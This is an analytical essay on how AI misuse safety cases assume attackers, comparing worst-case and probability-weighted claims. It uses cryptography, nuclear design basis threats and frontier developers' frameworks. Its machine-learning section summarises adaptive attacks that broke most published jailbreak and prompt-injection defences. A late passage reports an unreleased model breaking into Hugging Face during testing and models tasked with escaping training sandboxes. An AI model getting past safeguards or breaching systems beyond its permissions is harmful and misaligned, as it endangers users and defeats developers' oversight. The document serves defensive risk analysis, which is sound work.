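# Worst-case and probability-weighted attackers in arguments about AI misuse risk

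## What a misuse argument has to assume about attackers

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI system to take harmful actions against the developer's intent. Its example is a hacker who uses a model to help attack critical infrastructure. It distinguishes misuse from misalignment, where the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and from mistakes, where the system causes harm without knowing that it will.

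A developer arguing that a system is safe from misuse has to assume something about the people who will try to misuse it. Security engineers usually assume a capable attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. Risk analysts usually estimate how often each kind of attacker will try and how often they will succeed, then take an average. The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system.

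### Safeguards, jailbreaks and uplift

A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop misuse, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests, screening inputs and outputs with classifiers, or monitoring accounts and banning some of them. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, also counts measures that keep dangerous users off the system and maintenance that keeps the other safeguards working as new attacks appear.

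A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for instance by hiding the request inside a role-play or a code. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, though definitions vary. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, require a method that turns any question into a prompt whose answer is as good as unrestricted access would give. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, require only a success rate above 75% in at least one field of misuse. By that standard, they found universal jailbreaks in two of four flagship models in July 2026 and none in the other two.

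The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates the hazard (a category of harm, such as violent crime), the attack (the trick that draws out the bad behaviour) and the risk (the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity). A jailbreak test measures how well the attack works. Estimating the risk also requires estimating who would use the attack and what they would manage to do with the answers. A draft guideline from the US standards agency NIST, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), likewise treats misuse risk as depending partly on the motives, resources and constraints of malicious actors, and on society's defences, as well as on the model.

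Misuse risk also depends on what attackers could do without the AI system. Uplift is the additional harm an attacker can do with it. A chemist who already knows a synthesis gains nothing from a model that recites it. Researchers look for uplift by giving some people a model and others only a baseline such as the internet. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this design an uplift study in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

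A misuse argument needs a threat model, which states who might attack, with what resources and knowledge, and to what end. NIST asks developers to write one for each serious danger, listing the actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks where the model helps, and the resulting harm. A criminal organisation and a nation state need separate entries, even though both may want the same help with finding software flaws. Analysts can't model every person separately, so they group people with similar skill, money, time and access into attacker classes and treat the members of each class alike. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale that runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of institutions with real cyber capability.

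The whole argument is set out in a safety case, a kind of document long used in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. It has four parts: objectives that the system must meet, arguments that it meets them, evidence for the arguments, and a scope within which they hold. The reader is to presume the system unsafe until the developer's case persuades them otherwise. The scope includes the attackers considered, and the choice of attackers also changes what the objectives mean, since being safe enough against a bored student is a much weaker property than being safe enough against a state laboratory. The AI Security Institute therefore advises developers to name the threat actors they have in mind when they state what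 their safeguards must achieve.

### Two forms of claim

The objective of a misuse safety case can take one of two forms. A worst-case claim puts a limit on every attacker in a class:

H(a) ≤ L, for every a in A

Here A is the set of attackers that the threat model allows, a is any one of them, H(a) is the uplift from one attempt by that attacker, measured in deaths or dollars, and L is the limit. A single attacker with H(a) above L refutes the claim. Anyone who argues this way makes a worst-case assumption, because they judge the defence by the most damaging attacker in A, however unlikely that attacker is. The formula leaves out how many such attackers there are and how often they try.

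Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) make roughly this kind of claim about cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. The system must not let a technical non-expert perform like someone from a higher tier, such as a cybersecurity apprentice. They state the overall risk limit in words because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical one.

A probability-weighted claim puts one limit on the sum:

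Σᵢ nᵢ · qᵢ · dᵢ ≤ T

The index i runs over attacker classes. For each class, nᵢ is the number of attempts per year, qᵢ is how much the AI system raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, and dᵢ is the harm a successful attempt causes. T is the most added harm per year that the developer or a regulator will accept. The structure comes from ordinary risk analysis. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk as the frequency of attempts times the probability of success times the harm. They split the frequency into the number of actors and the number of attempts each makes per year.

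Writing the uplift as nᵢ · qᵢ · dᵢ takes a shortcut. It assumes that the AI system changes only the chance of success. In fact it might also tempt more people to try, or put richer and better defended targets within reach. With p for the total chance of success and a prime for the world that has the AI system in it, the full sum is

Σᵢ (n′ᵢ · p′ᵢ · d′ᵢ − nᵢ · pᵢ · dᵢ) ≤ T

and it reduces to the shorter one when n and d stay put and q = p′ − p. The shortcut is not harmless for real cases. When Murray, Quarks and colleagues modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, no single factor drove the increase in risk; the number of actors, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed.

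L is harm per attempt and T is harm per year, so they can't be compared directly. Converting one into the other requires an estimate of how many attempts to expect each year, which a worst-case claim doesn't include.

### Three things called "worst case"

People who say they have assumed the worst case may mean the attacker's strategy, the choice of attacker, or the size of the harm.

Take strategy. Write S(a) for everything attacker a is able to try, and h(a, s) for the uplift when a tries strategy s. Then

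H(a) = the largest value of h(a, s) over all s in S(a)

so the attacker finds the most damaging move within reach. An analyst who averaged over strategies would ask what such people typically do, and plenty of novices might paste in an old jailbreak from a forum and give up when it fails. Shah and colleagues lean towards the maximum. A real attacker may put in far more effort than a red team, the people who attack the system as a test, so they give the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser ones to beat.

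A developer can be strict about strategy and still generous about who is attacking, because the most capable attacker class depends entirely on where A stops. Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are well paid for success and more competent on average than the people they stand in for. Those people are novices, defined as individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. This makes for a conservative estimate, one set so that any error overstates the risk, but it is conservative about novices only. Their top-level claim, meanwhile, is probability-weighted: expected large-scale harm stays below a threshold. (Where they themselves write "worst case", they mean yet another thing, the sudden failure of the safeguards during deployment.)

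How much harm to assume is a separate question, and a method can assume a reasonable worst case while still estimating how likely it is. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) takes this approach to emergency planning. It describes each danger by a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version after planners have excluded highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, that means symptomatic infection in up to half the population. Officials then estimate the likelihood of that scenario, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two for malicious threats, which can change faster. They put the likelihood of the pandemic scenario at 5–25%.

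### An invented system

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose an AI system could help people carry out a mass-casualty attack, and three classes of attacker want to attempt one. Novices try often and nearly always fail. Skilled teams try twice a year. Expert groups, the rare actors with both expert skill and the will to cause mass harm, make 0.02 attempts a year, or one every fifty years.

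| | Novices | Skilled teams | Expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year (n) | 200 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Added chance of success (q) | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Deaths per success (d) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Added deaths per attempt (q · d) | 0.1 | 10 | 50,000 |
| Added successes per year (n · q) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Expected added deaths per year (n · q · d) | 20 | 20 | 1,000 |

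The total is 1,040 expected added deaths a year. The system causes about one extra successful attack every 200 years, so in almost every year it adds no deaths. Most of the average comes from an expert attack that happens once in a thousand years. If T is 100 deaths a year, the system fails the probability-weighted test by a factor of ten, almost entirely because of the term for expert groups, which is proportional to the guess of 0.02.

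Whether a worst-case claim holds depends on which attackers are in A. Suppose the limit L is one added death per attempt. The claim holds if A contains only novices, who add 0.1 deaths per attempt. It fails if A also includes skilled teams, who add 10 deaths per attempt, even though the two classes do equal harm over a year. If A includes expert groups, the system exceeds the limit by a factor of 50,000. Because a worst-case claim ignores how often attacks happen, it can also make a system look safer than it is. With a hundred times as many novices, the claim about them would still hold, but their expected toll would rise from 20 deaths a year to 2,000.

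These figures are for the worst-case attacker but still average over success and failure within an attempt. Someone who insisted on the largest possible harm would drop q from the calculation, because even a novice's attempt could kill 10,000 people. No class would then pass at any limit below 10,000, and no safeguard would help unless it reduced the added chance of success to exactly zero.

The assessment also depends on how the limit counts harm. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if the yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. The invented system causes such events at a rate of 0.005 a year, fifty thousand times that limit. But an attack that kills 10,000 people and one that kills a million each count as one event under this limit. Expert groups account for a fifth of these events and novices for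 two fifths, yet expert groups account for 96% of expected deaths.

Developers have had good reason to worry about novices. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices with biological weapons. For the invented system, a claim confined to novices succeeds in both forms, at 0.1 deaths per attempt and 20 deaths a year, but it leaves out 1,020 of the 1,040 expected deaths, including the 1,000 from expert groups. More testing by a red team that stands in for novices would not cover those deaths, because it measures only the first column of the table.

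A careful safety case therefore needs a further premise, that the system gives no dangerous help to anybody else. Clymer and colleagues state this premise explicitly. Their argument includes the claim that the AI system can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route, and it rests on experts' reading of capability tests. Goemans and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by starting with the easiest attacks, reasoning that a system that cannot enable even those is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. This is sensible for a weak system that fails the basic tasks outright, but much less safe for a capable one, because novices may fail for want of laboratory skill or materials that no AI system supplies, while an expert group may be stuck on a single step that the system can explain. Murray, Quarks and colleagues found no consistent pattern across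 their nine models of cyberattacks in whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more. Their figures come from estimates by experts and by language models playing experts, and they advise against basing decisions on the exact values.

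## The case for assuming a capable attacker who adapts

A security engineer looking at the invented system would go straight to the column for expert groups, and would not care much whether they make 0.02 attempts a year or 0.2. The engineer would care whether an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes method in response, can get through. This view rests on four premises: attackers choose where to strike, they learn how the defence works, a method that one of them finds soon becomes available to others, and defenders can't list every attack in advance. If all four hold, success against past attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop future ones, and only a defence that holds against the most capable attacker in scope deserves trust.

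### Attackers who choose, learn and share

In *Class Breaks*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2016) contrasts floods with attackers, who study what the defender has built and aim for the gap. An engineer can set the height of a levee from the record of past floods, but past attacks are a poorer guide to future ones because people chose them to suit the old defences. If a filter blocks 99 of 100 equally damaging ways to get an answer out of a model, it stops 99% of attackers who pick a method at random, but it does nothing to stop an attacker who seeks out the remaining one.

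The new method can also be nastier than the old one. In *Security Risks of Biometrics*, a post on Schneier on Security, Schneier cites a BBC report about a gang in Malaysia that chopped off a car owner's finger to steal a Mercedes with a fingerprint lock. An analyst with years of data on hot-wired cars would not have predicted this attack from that data.

Looking for such gaps takes what Schneier (2008), in *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, calls the security mindset. Security people think about how to make things fail, while engineers normally think about how to make them work. His example is a children's ant farm that comes without ants, so the buyer fills in a card and the company posts a tube of them. A friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier noticed that the company would send live ants to any address he gave it.

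The idea that attackers learn the defence is older than computers. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for an army's cipher. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy could capture it without doing any harm. By the system he meant the tables, code books and machines, as distinct from the key, which the correspondents can change at any time. An army has to issue its code book to so many people that every engagement risks losing a copy, even if all its clerks are loyal. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

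Kerckhoffs thought a military cipher should resist attack for more than a few hours. Some officers of his day argued that three or four hours was enough, because orders in wartime don't matter for longer than that. Kerckhoffs thought this argument sounded reasonable but was wrong. A besieged commander's message to the relieving army stays sensitive for much longer, and an enemy who has worked out one message can immediately read every other message under the same key.

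Claude Shannon made the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), his mathematical theory of ciphers. In it, the enemy knows the whole system, including how likely the sender is to pick each key, and lacks only the key itself. Shannon called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system eventually. He compared it to game theory, where a player assumes that the opponent has discovered their strategy.

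Shannon's theory assigns probabilities to keys and messages, but not to the enemy's skill or intentions. A designer can state the probability of a key with confidence because they built the device that picks it. Shannon was more wary of other probabilities. He wrote that the prior probabilities for a message between Martian invaders would be too uncertain to mean anything. He thought most practical cases in cryptography lay between these two extremes, and that only extreme errors in the probabilities would do much damage there.

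Once one attacker has found a method, others can use it. Schneier uses the term "class break" for a flaw that opens a whole class of systems at once. A burglar has to pick mechanical locks one at a time, but someone who finds a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can make a card that opens every room, and can publish software that lets people with no skill do the same. He likens the change to moving from house fires, which strike a few homes a year, to earthquakes, which strike everyone in town or no one. He grants that insurers can handle both, but he expects more need for the precautionary principle, which he describes as holding back a technology that hasn't been proven secure when the potential harm is great enough.

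Even if a safety case covers only novices, its worst-case claim depends partly on what experts have found and published. When an expert posts a working jailbreak, it enters S(a), the set of strategies open to attacker a, for every novice who can find the post. A developer who runs the model on its own servers can block the jailbreak, which limits how long it does damage, but one who has released the model's weights for download can't recall the copies.

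### Why nobody can list the attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. Designers are bad at this even with very small systems.

In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, Dolev and Yao (1983) study protocols for sending a secret over a network using public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message for a given user but only that user can decrypt it. In their first protocol, the receiver confirms a message by sending it back, encrypted for whoever appears to have sent it. A saboteur can intercept the message, forward it under their own name, and get back a copy they can read. Putting the sender's name inside the encrypted text fixes this, and Dolev and Yao prove the repaired version secure. They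 then show that adding another layer of encryption, which looks like an improvement, makes the protocol breakable again.

The attacker in Dolev and Yao's model has become a standard one. This saboteur is a legitimate user of the network who can obtain any message on it and can start a conversation with anybody or be contacted by them. Some attacks work only if a particular user happens to start a conversation at a convenient time. Dolev and Yao still count a protocol as insecure if it is open to such an attack, because their definition concerns "the worst-case possibility". Their one limit on the saboteur is the assumption that nobody can break the encryption itself.

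A designer who can't foresee every attack can still remove oddities from a system. Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a technology policy blog post, is a reply to the ant-farm essay. Its example is companies that emailed customers from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Somebody registered the domain and received the replies and bounced messages, which included bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. A sufficiently clever company might have foreseen this, but one that avoided any failure it couldn't account for would have been safe without being clever. The post's advice is to assume that somebody is cleverer and more motivated than you are.

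### How a proof can cover every attacker

Cryptographers have a way round the impossible list. As Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe it, formal definitions of security range over all possible attackers who stay within some computing limit. In symbols,

Pr[A breaks the cipher] ≤ ε, for every algorithm A that takes at most t steps

This has the same form as the worst-case claim H(a) ≤ L, with programs in place of people. The usual proof is a reduction. The cryptographer supposes that some program breaks the cipher, without assuming how it works, and shows how to use it in a second program that would solve a mathematical problem thought to be too hard for the available computing power. If the problem is that hard, the first program can't exist. The proof therefore covers attacks that no one has thought of, but it depends on the problem being as hard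 as believed.

Cryptographers can ignore the number of attackers because ε is so small. If a key is chosen at random from 2¹²⁸ possibilities, an attacker who can only guess, and has enough computing power to try 2⁸⁰ keys, succeeds with probability 2⁻⁴⁸, or about one in 280 trillion. That probability is the same for a student and an intelligence agency with the same computing power. A million such attackers together have at most about one chance in 280 million. The worst-case and probability-weighted claims therefore lead to the same conclusion for any believable number of attackers.

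Nobody has a proof of this kind for refusal training or for a classifier, and it is hard to see how one would work without a mathematical definition of a harmful request. Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCrypt*, get worst-case guarantees for AI agents that handle private records by taking the model out of the decision. Ordinary software encrypts each record before the agent passes it on, so even a confused or manipulated agent can only give the wrong person text they can't read. Across 914 test scenarios, the agents reasoned correctly in at least 84%, and privacy held in all of them. Encryption helps less against misuse by the user, because the person who wants the dangerous answer is the one the system is supposed to be talking to, and someone or something has to judge whether the request is acceptable.

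### The record in machine learning

Without a proof that a safeguard works, the evidence for it is that people tried to break it and failed. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on how hard they tried, and machine-learning researchers have repeatedly found that designers had not tried hard enough to break their own safeguards.

The first long run of failures involved adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier gets them wrong. Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from the 2018 programme of ICLR, a leading conference, that were claimed to be robust against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven shared a flaw. They made the classifier's mistakes harder for standard attacks to find without removing them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, while staying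 within each paper's own threat model. Another defence, which trains the network on fresh attacks as it learns, held up as claimed, and the network still classified 47% of images correctly under attack.

Researchers learned from this and began testing their own defences against adaptive attacks. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences from leading conferences, all of which had been through attempts at such tests. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, so each attack had to be tailored to its defence. This makes it hard to certify a defence with a fixed list of tests.

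People were better at attacking language models than existing programs were. Li et al. (2024) report in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks yet* that humans using several turns of conversation succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated attacks beat less than 10% of the time.

Nasr and his co-authors, who come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and elsewhere, ran the broadest test so far. They took twelve published defences, most of which had originally shown attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with methods tuned to it. Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others prompt injection, where a third party plants instructions in an email or web page so that a model reading it acts against its own user. The table gives the results of their automated attacks.

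| Type of defence | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
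| | MELON | 95% |

The rates had been much lower against fixed attacks. On a standard set of them, the rate was as low as 1% for the two defences in the first row, and the MetaSecAlign paper had reported 2%.

MELON offers a small test of Kerckhoffs's rule because it relies on a check that attackers aren't supposed to know about. Attackers who knew nothing about the defence still succeeded 76% of the time, and full knowledge raised that to 95%. Secrecy therefore reduced the success rate by about 19 percentage points, but still left it far too high.

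Nasr and his co-authors also ran an online contest with more than 500 human red-teamers. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded in 69% and the humans in 100%. The human figure counts a scenario as broken if any participant broke it. It therefore doesn't show how well the typical participant did, but it is a fair measure of the best attacker in a crowd of 500, which is what a worst-case claim needs.

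These rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks differ between them. The attackers also had ample computing power, and Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They accept that filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. In their view, a test can never prove a defence robust and can at most show that a serious attempt failed to break it. By that standard, Timm and colleagues' failure to find universal jailbreaks in two flagship models in July 2026 is evidence in those models' favour, in proportion to the effort behind it.

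*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, June 2026) adds a complication by showing that naming the attacker isn't enough. It looks at a different kind of misuse, distillation, in which someone trains a cheaper "student" model on a stronger model's answers, often against the provider's wishes. The paper tests a defence that subtly spoils the answers so that the student learns less from them. The defence's designers had reported that it cut the student's accuracy by about 40% while reducing the quality of the original model by 20%.

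Libon and her co-authors first kept the designers' threat model, in which the attacker sends 5,231 maths questions once each. The designers had tested an attacker who trains on the answers as they arrive. An attacker who first did some simple processing on their own computer, with no extra queries, recovered much of the lost accuracy. At the stronger settings, the original test had suggested that the spoiled answers harmed the student model, but after the processing they helped it. The researchers then loosened the threat model. Doubling the number of queries almost cancelled the defence at its three weakest settings, and one additional input feature, which some providers offer and others have removed, gave the student about five more percentage points.

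The strategy set S(a) was the same in the first two tests. The designers had evaluated one ordinary strategy, and Libon and colleagues looked for a better one, so they disagreed about h(a, s), not about who was attacking. A claim to have assumed "an attacker with 5,231 queries" is therefore incomplete until somebody has searched hard for the best use of those queries. In the same paper, Libon and colleagues still want budgets limited to the resources a real attacker could use, given alternatives such as training a comparable model from scratch.

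### From a broken defence to mass harm

These studies are strong evidence that capable people can break most safeguards that rely on a model's judgement, but much weaker evidence that somebody will break one to kill people. The attackers were researchers and volunteers. Of the twelve defences in the 2025 tests, only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against jailbreaks. The other ten were tested against prompt injection, where success might mean adding a stranger to a company's chat. Even a successful jailbreak does not show who would use the answers or what harm they could do with them.

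The security mindset is meant for noticing weaknesses, not for answering those questions. Schneier discusses a student who found that a car dealership would hand over a serviced car to anyone who gave the owner's last name. He cares that she noticed the gap, and leaves open whether the dealership should worry, since that depends on liability and insurance. Princeton CITP likewise accepts that many harmless failures stay harmless. Ranking a gap against other dangers takes more evidence than noticing it, and a worst-case argument about AI misuse can move from noticing to ranking without that evidence. The security researcher Cormac Herley goes further, objecting that no observation could refute claims of this kind.

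Engineers have a good reply, which is that a popular model meets an enormous number of people. If each of N users independently has probability p of being a strong attacker who tries, the chance that at least one turns up is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a model has 100 million users, and one in ten million is both able and inclined to hunt for a serious jailbreak (these figures are invented). The developer should expect ten such people, and the chance of there being none is about one in 22,000. Assuming a strong attacker is therefore a good forecast if the question is only whether somebody will get past the safeguards. Skilled people break models for fun, reputation or pay, so the proportion of such users need not be tiny.

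If people who have expert skill and also want mass deaths make up one in ten billion users, however, the same formula gives a chance of only about 1%. Sharing narrows the gap, because a would-be attacker who can't find a jailbreak can get one that a hobbyist posted on a forum. But sharing doesn't increase the number of people who want to cause mass deaths, or give them the laboratory skill that the rest of the attack may require.

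Nobody has to rely on the formula for distillation, because providers have already reported distillation attacks on their models. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, routed queries through disguised third parties to avoid detection. The money to be made attracted strong attackers. For mass-casualty attacks, an engineer who argues from the size of the user base has to estimate how many of those users are potential attackers of this kind, and so is also weighting attackers by likelihood.

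## Where the worst case stops: attacker classes in practice

Even the strictest security models limit the attacker somewhere. Cryptographers cap the number of computing steps an attacker can take, and Dolev and Yao's saboteur cannot break the encryption. To earn the American TL-30 rating, a safe's door has to withstand testers with ordinary hand and power tools for 30 minutes of working time. Alarm companies and the police have to deal with burglars who have longer than that.

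Some limit on which attackers a defence must stop is unavoidable. No power station can hold off an army, and a model that nobody could ever misuse would have to refuse a good deal of ordinary chemistry. People argue about who sets that limit and on what grounds, and in nuclear security they have done so since the 1960s.

### The attackers a nuclear plant must defeat

Nuclear regulators set their limit with a design basis threat, a description of the attackers that a plant's security must be able to defeat. A government authority writes it, starting from intelligence about who might attack, and the operator then designs fences, guard posts and procedures to match. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends this approach to its member states.

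The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission outlines the attackers a nuclear plant must be able to defend against at 10 CFR 73.1. They have military skills and are willing to kill or be killed. They know enough about the plant to pick out the equipment they need to destroy. They carry silenced automatic weapons and explosives, may split into several groups, and have help from an insider, who might pass on information, switch off alarms or join the fighting. The plant also has to cope with vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The Commission does not publish the exact number of attackers. Before September 2001 it was widely reported to be three, plus one insider.

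Nuclear plants face a worst-case test for the attackers their operators must defend against. At least once every three years, a mock attack force tries to fight its way to each plant's vital equipment, and the guards' performance is judged without regard to how rare real assaults on reactors are. Operators have no such duty for attackers outside this class, who are the state's responsibility.

The US government drew part of this line in 1967, after an objector argued that Cuba might attack reactors planned for the Florida coast. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the nuclear regulator, ruled that operators need not design against attacks by an enemy of the United States. A federal court upheld the ruling the next year. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised the design basis threat in 2007, it based it on the attacks that a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend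 against. It left out deliberate airliner crashes, reasoning that the armed forces and aviation security deal with them. The campaign group Public Citizen challenged the omission in court and lost in 2009. That year the Commission began requiring designers of new reactors to assess what a large airliner crash would do to the reactors, but it treated such a crash as beyond the design basis.

Much of the criticism of the 2007 test starts from the fact that it considers what guards can do rather than what attackers might do. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Commission's process in 2006 and found it generally logical. But the staff who assessed the threat had also collected the industry's comments on their draft. In the auditors' view, this made it look as though the Commission had changed the assumed threat to match what the industry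 thought it could feasibly defend against. The auditors also wanted the commissioners to have explicit criteria for approving changes. Watchdog groups such as the Project On Government Oversight have argued for years that the assumed attacking force is too small, often pointing to the 19 hijackers of September 2001.

The regulator justifies this limit by saying that the state will handle attackers the operator isn't required to defeat. That is a fair division of labour if the state has a plan for them, and a poor one if soldiers would reach the plant an hour after the guards had lost. Either way, the operator doesn't choose which attackers it has to defeat, whereas AI developers mostly do.

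### The attackers in AI frameworks

A report on current practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, describes how its members choose safeguards. They weigh factors including the capabilities and resources of threat actors, technical constraints, and how much risk they will accept. The attacker class is therefore partly a design decision, and in 2026 it determined whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stayed online.

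OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines attackers in biology by skill. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

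An expert who wants help with a known pathogen, much like the expert groups in the invented system, triggers neither threshold. Once a model is rated High, its safeguards also restrict the expert, but a model that doesn't help novices wouldn't get that rating.

OpenAI measures the help a model gives novices against the tools available in 2021, so a model doesn't fall below the threshold merely because a rival's model already offers the same help. Under a separate clause, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the other developer's.

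For safeguards against malicious users, the standard is that OpenAI should address "all plausible known vectors" of severe harm. "All" is worst-case language, but "plausible" requires a judgement of likelihood. "Known" is the most awkward word, because it excludes the attacks that worry security engineers most, those nobody has found yet. OpenAI partly makes up for this elsewhere in the document by treating any one-off attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what attackers will manage later, and by listing the time taken to patch a new jailbreak among the things it might measure. It also accepts a different kind of argument, that the people with access won't misuse the model. Vetting customers shrinks the set A but leaves the model as breakable as before.

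Sorting attackers by skill works less well for cyberattacks. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability covers a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. If the model supplies the skill, a novice and a professional can do much the same damage, and the remaining differences between them are money, access and intent. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the company's Astra model meets the threshold, because with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. For such a model, a claim limited to novices is hardly easier to prove than a claim about all attackers.

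The framework is changing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Three months before that statement, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach when it published a separate document showing how its practices line up with Californian and European rules.

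OpenAI's November 2026 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers the whole path from training to release. Judging by EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, much of it treats the model itself as an attacker, a possibility that older documents on misuse hardly considered. OpenAI has teams of its own models try to escape from the isolated environments where it trains new ones, and it does not claim that those environments are impossible to breach. On misuse by people, EconoTimes reports that outside parties test the protections of the most capable models.

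Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version in force in May 2025, resembles OpenAI's framework in biology. Its stricter protections, ASL-3, apply once a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction. The next threshold concerns help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Expert groups without a state behind them again fall between the two. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic has to show through red-teaming that attackers with realistic access and resources are highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. It first applied ASL-3 that month, to Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Its report on the decision concentrates on universal jailbreaks and on help with long, multi-step work.

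Anthropic is more explicit about which attackers it leaves out when it discusses the theft of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Its ASL-3 security standard covers criminal gangs, terrorist organisations and corporate spies. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company and, by the policy's estimate, about ten non-state groups that have state-level backing and can develop attacks on previously unknown flaws. Although the company wrote it itself, this list is the closest thing in the AI documents to a design basis threat.

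Google DeepMind's approach concerns attackers' effort more than their identity. Shah and colleagues give their red teams extra advantages to stand in for the greater effort of real attackers. If a red team with these advantages fails, the developer learns something about stronger attackers, but nobody has established how many months of outside effort an advantage such as seeing the safeguard's design can replace.

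Government documents mostly leave the choice of attackers to the developer. The AI Security Institute's principles and NIST's draft guideline both call for named actors but don't specify who they should be. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which introduces a model for turning red-team results into expected harm, also accepts that other developers may need different threat models. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. It calls for estimates of both the probability and the severity of harm. It also says that developers' methods for testing a model should match the realistic abilities of the misuse actors in each scenario, some of whom might not be able to draw out the model's full capabilities.

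| Document | Attackers it covers | Attackers it leaves out | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| US design basis threat | A trained, armed group with inside help | Enemy states, attackers with airliners | Worst-case within the class |
| Anthropic's policy (May 2025), misuse | People with basic technical backgrounds | Independent expert groups, as a trigger | Mixed |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, biology | Novices with known threats, then experts with new ones | Experts with known threats, as a trigger | Mixed |
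| Google DeepMind's approach | Attackers who try harder than a red team can | Anyone the threat model omits | Worst-case about strategy |
| AI Security Institute's principles | Those the developer names | Anyone the developer doesn't name | Depends on the developer's stated requirement |
| EU Code of Practice | Realistic misuse actors in each scenario | No fixed class | Mixed |
| NIST's draft guideline | Each actor the developer profiles | No fixed class | Mostly probability-weighted |

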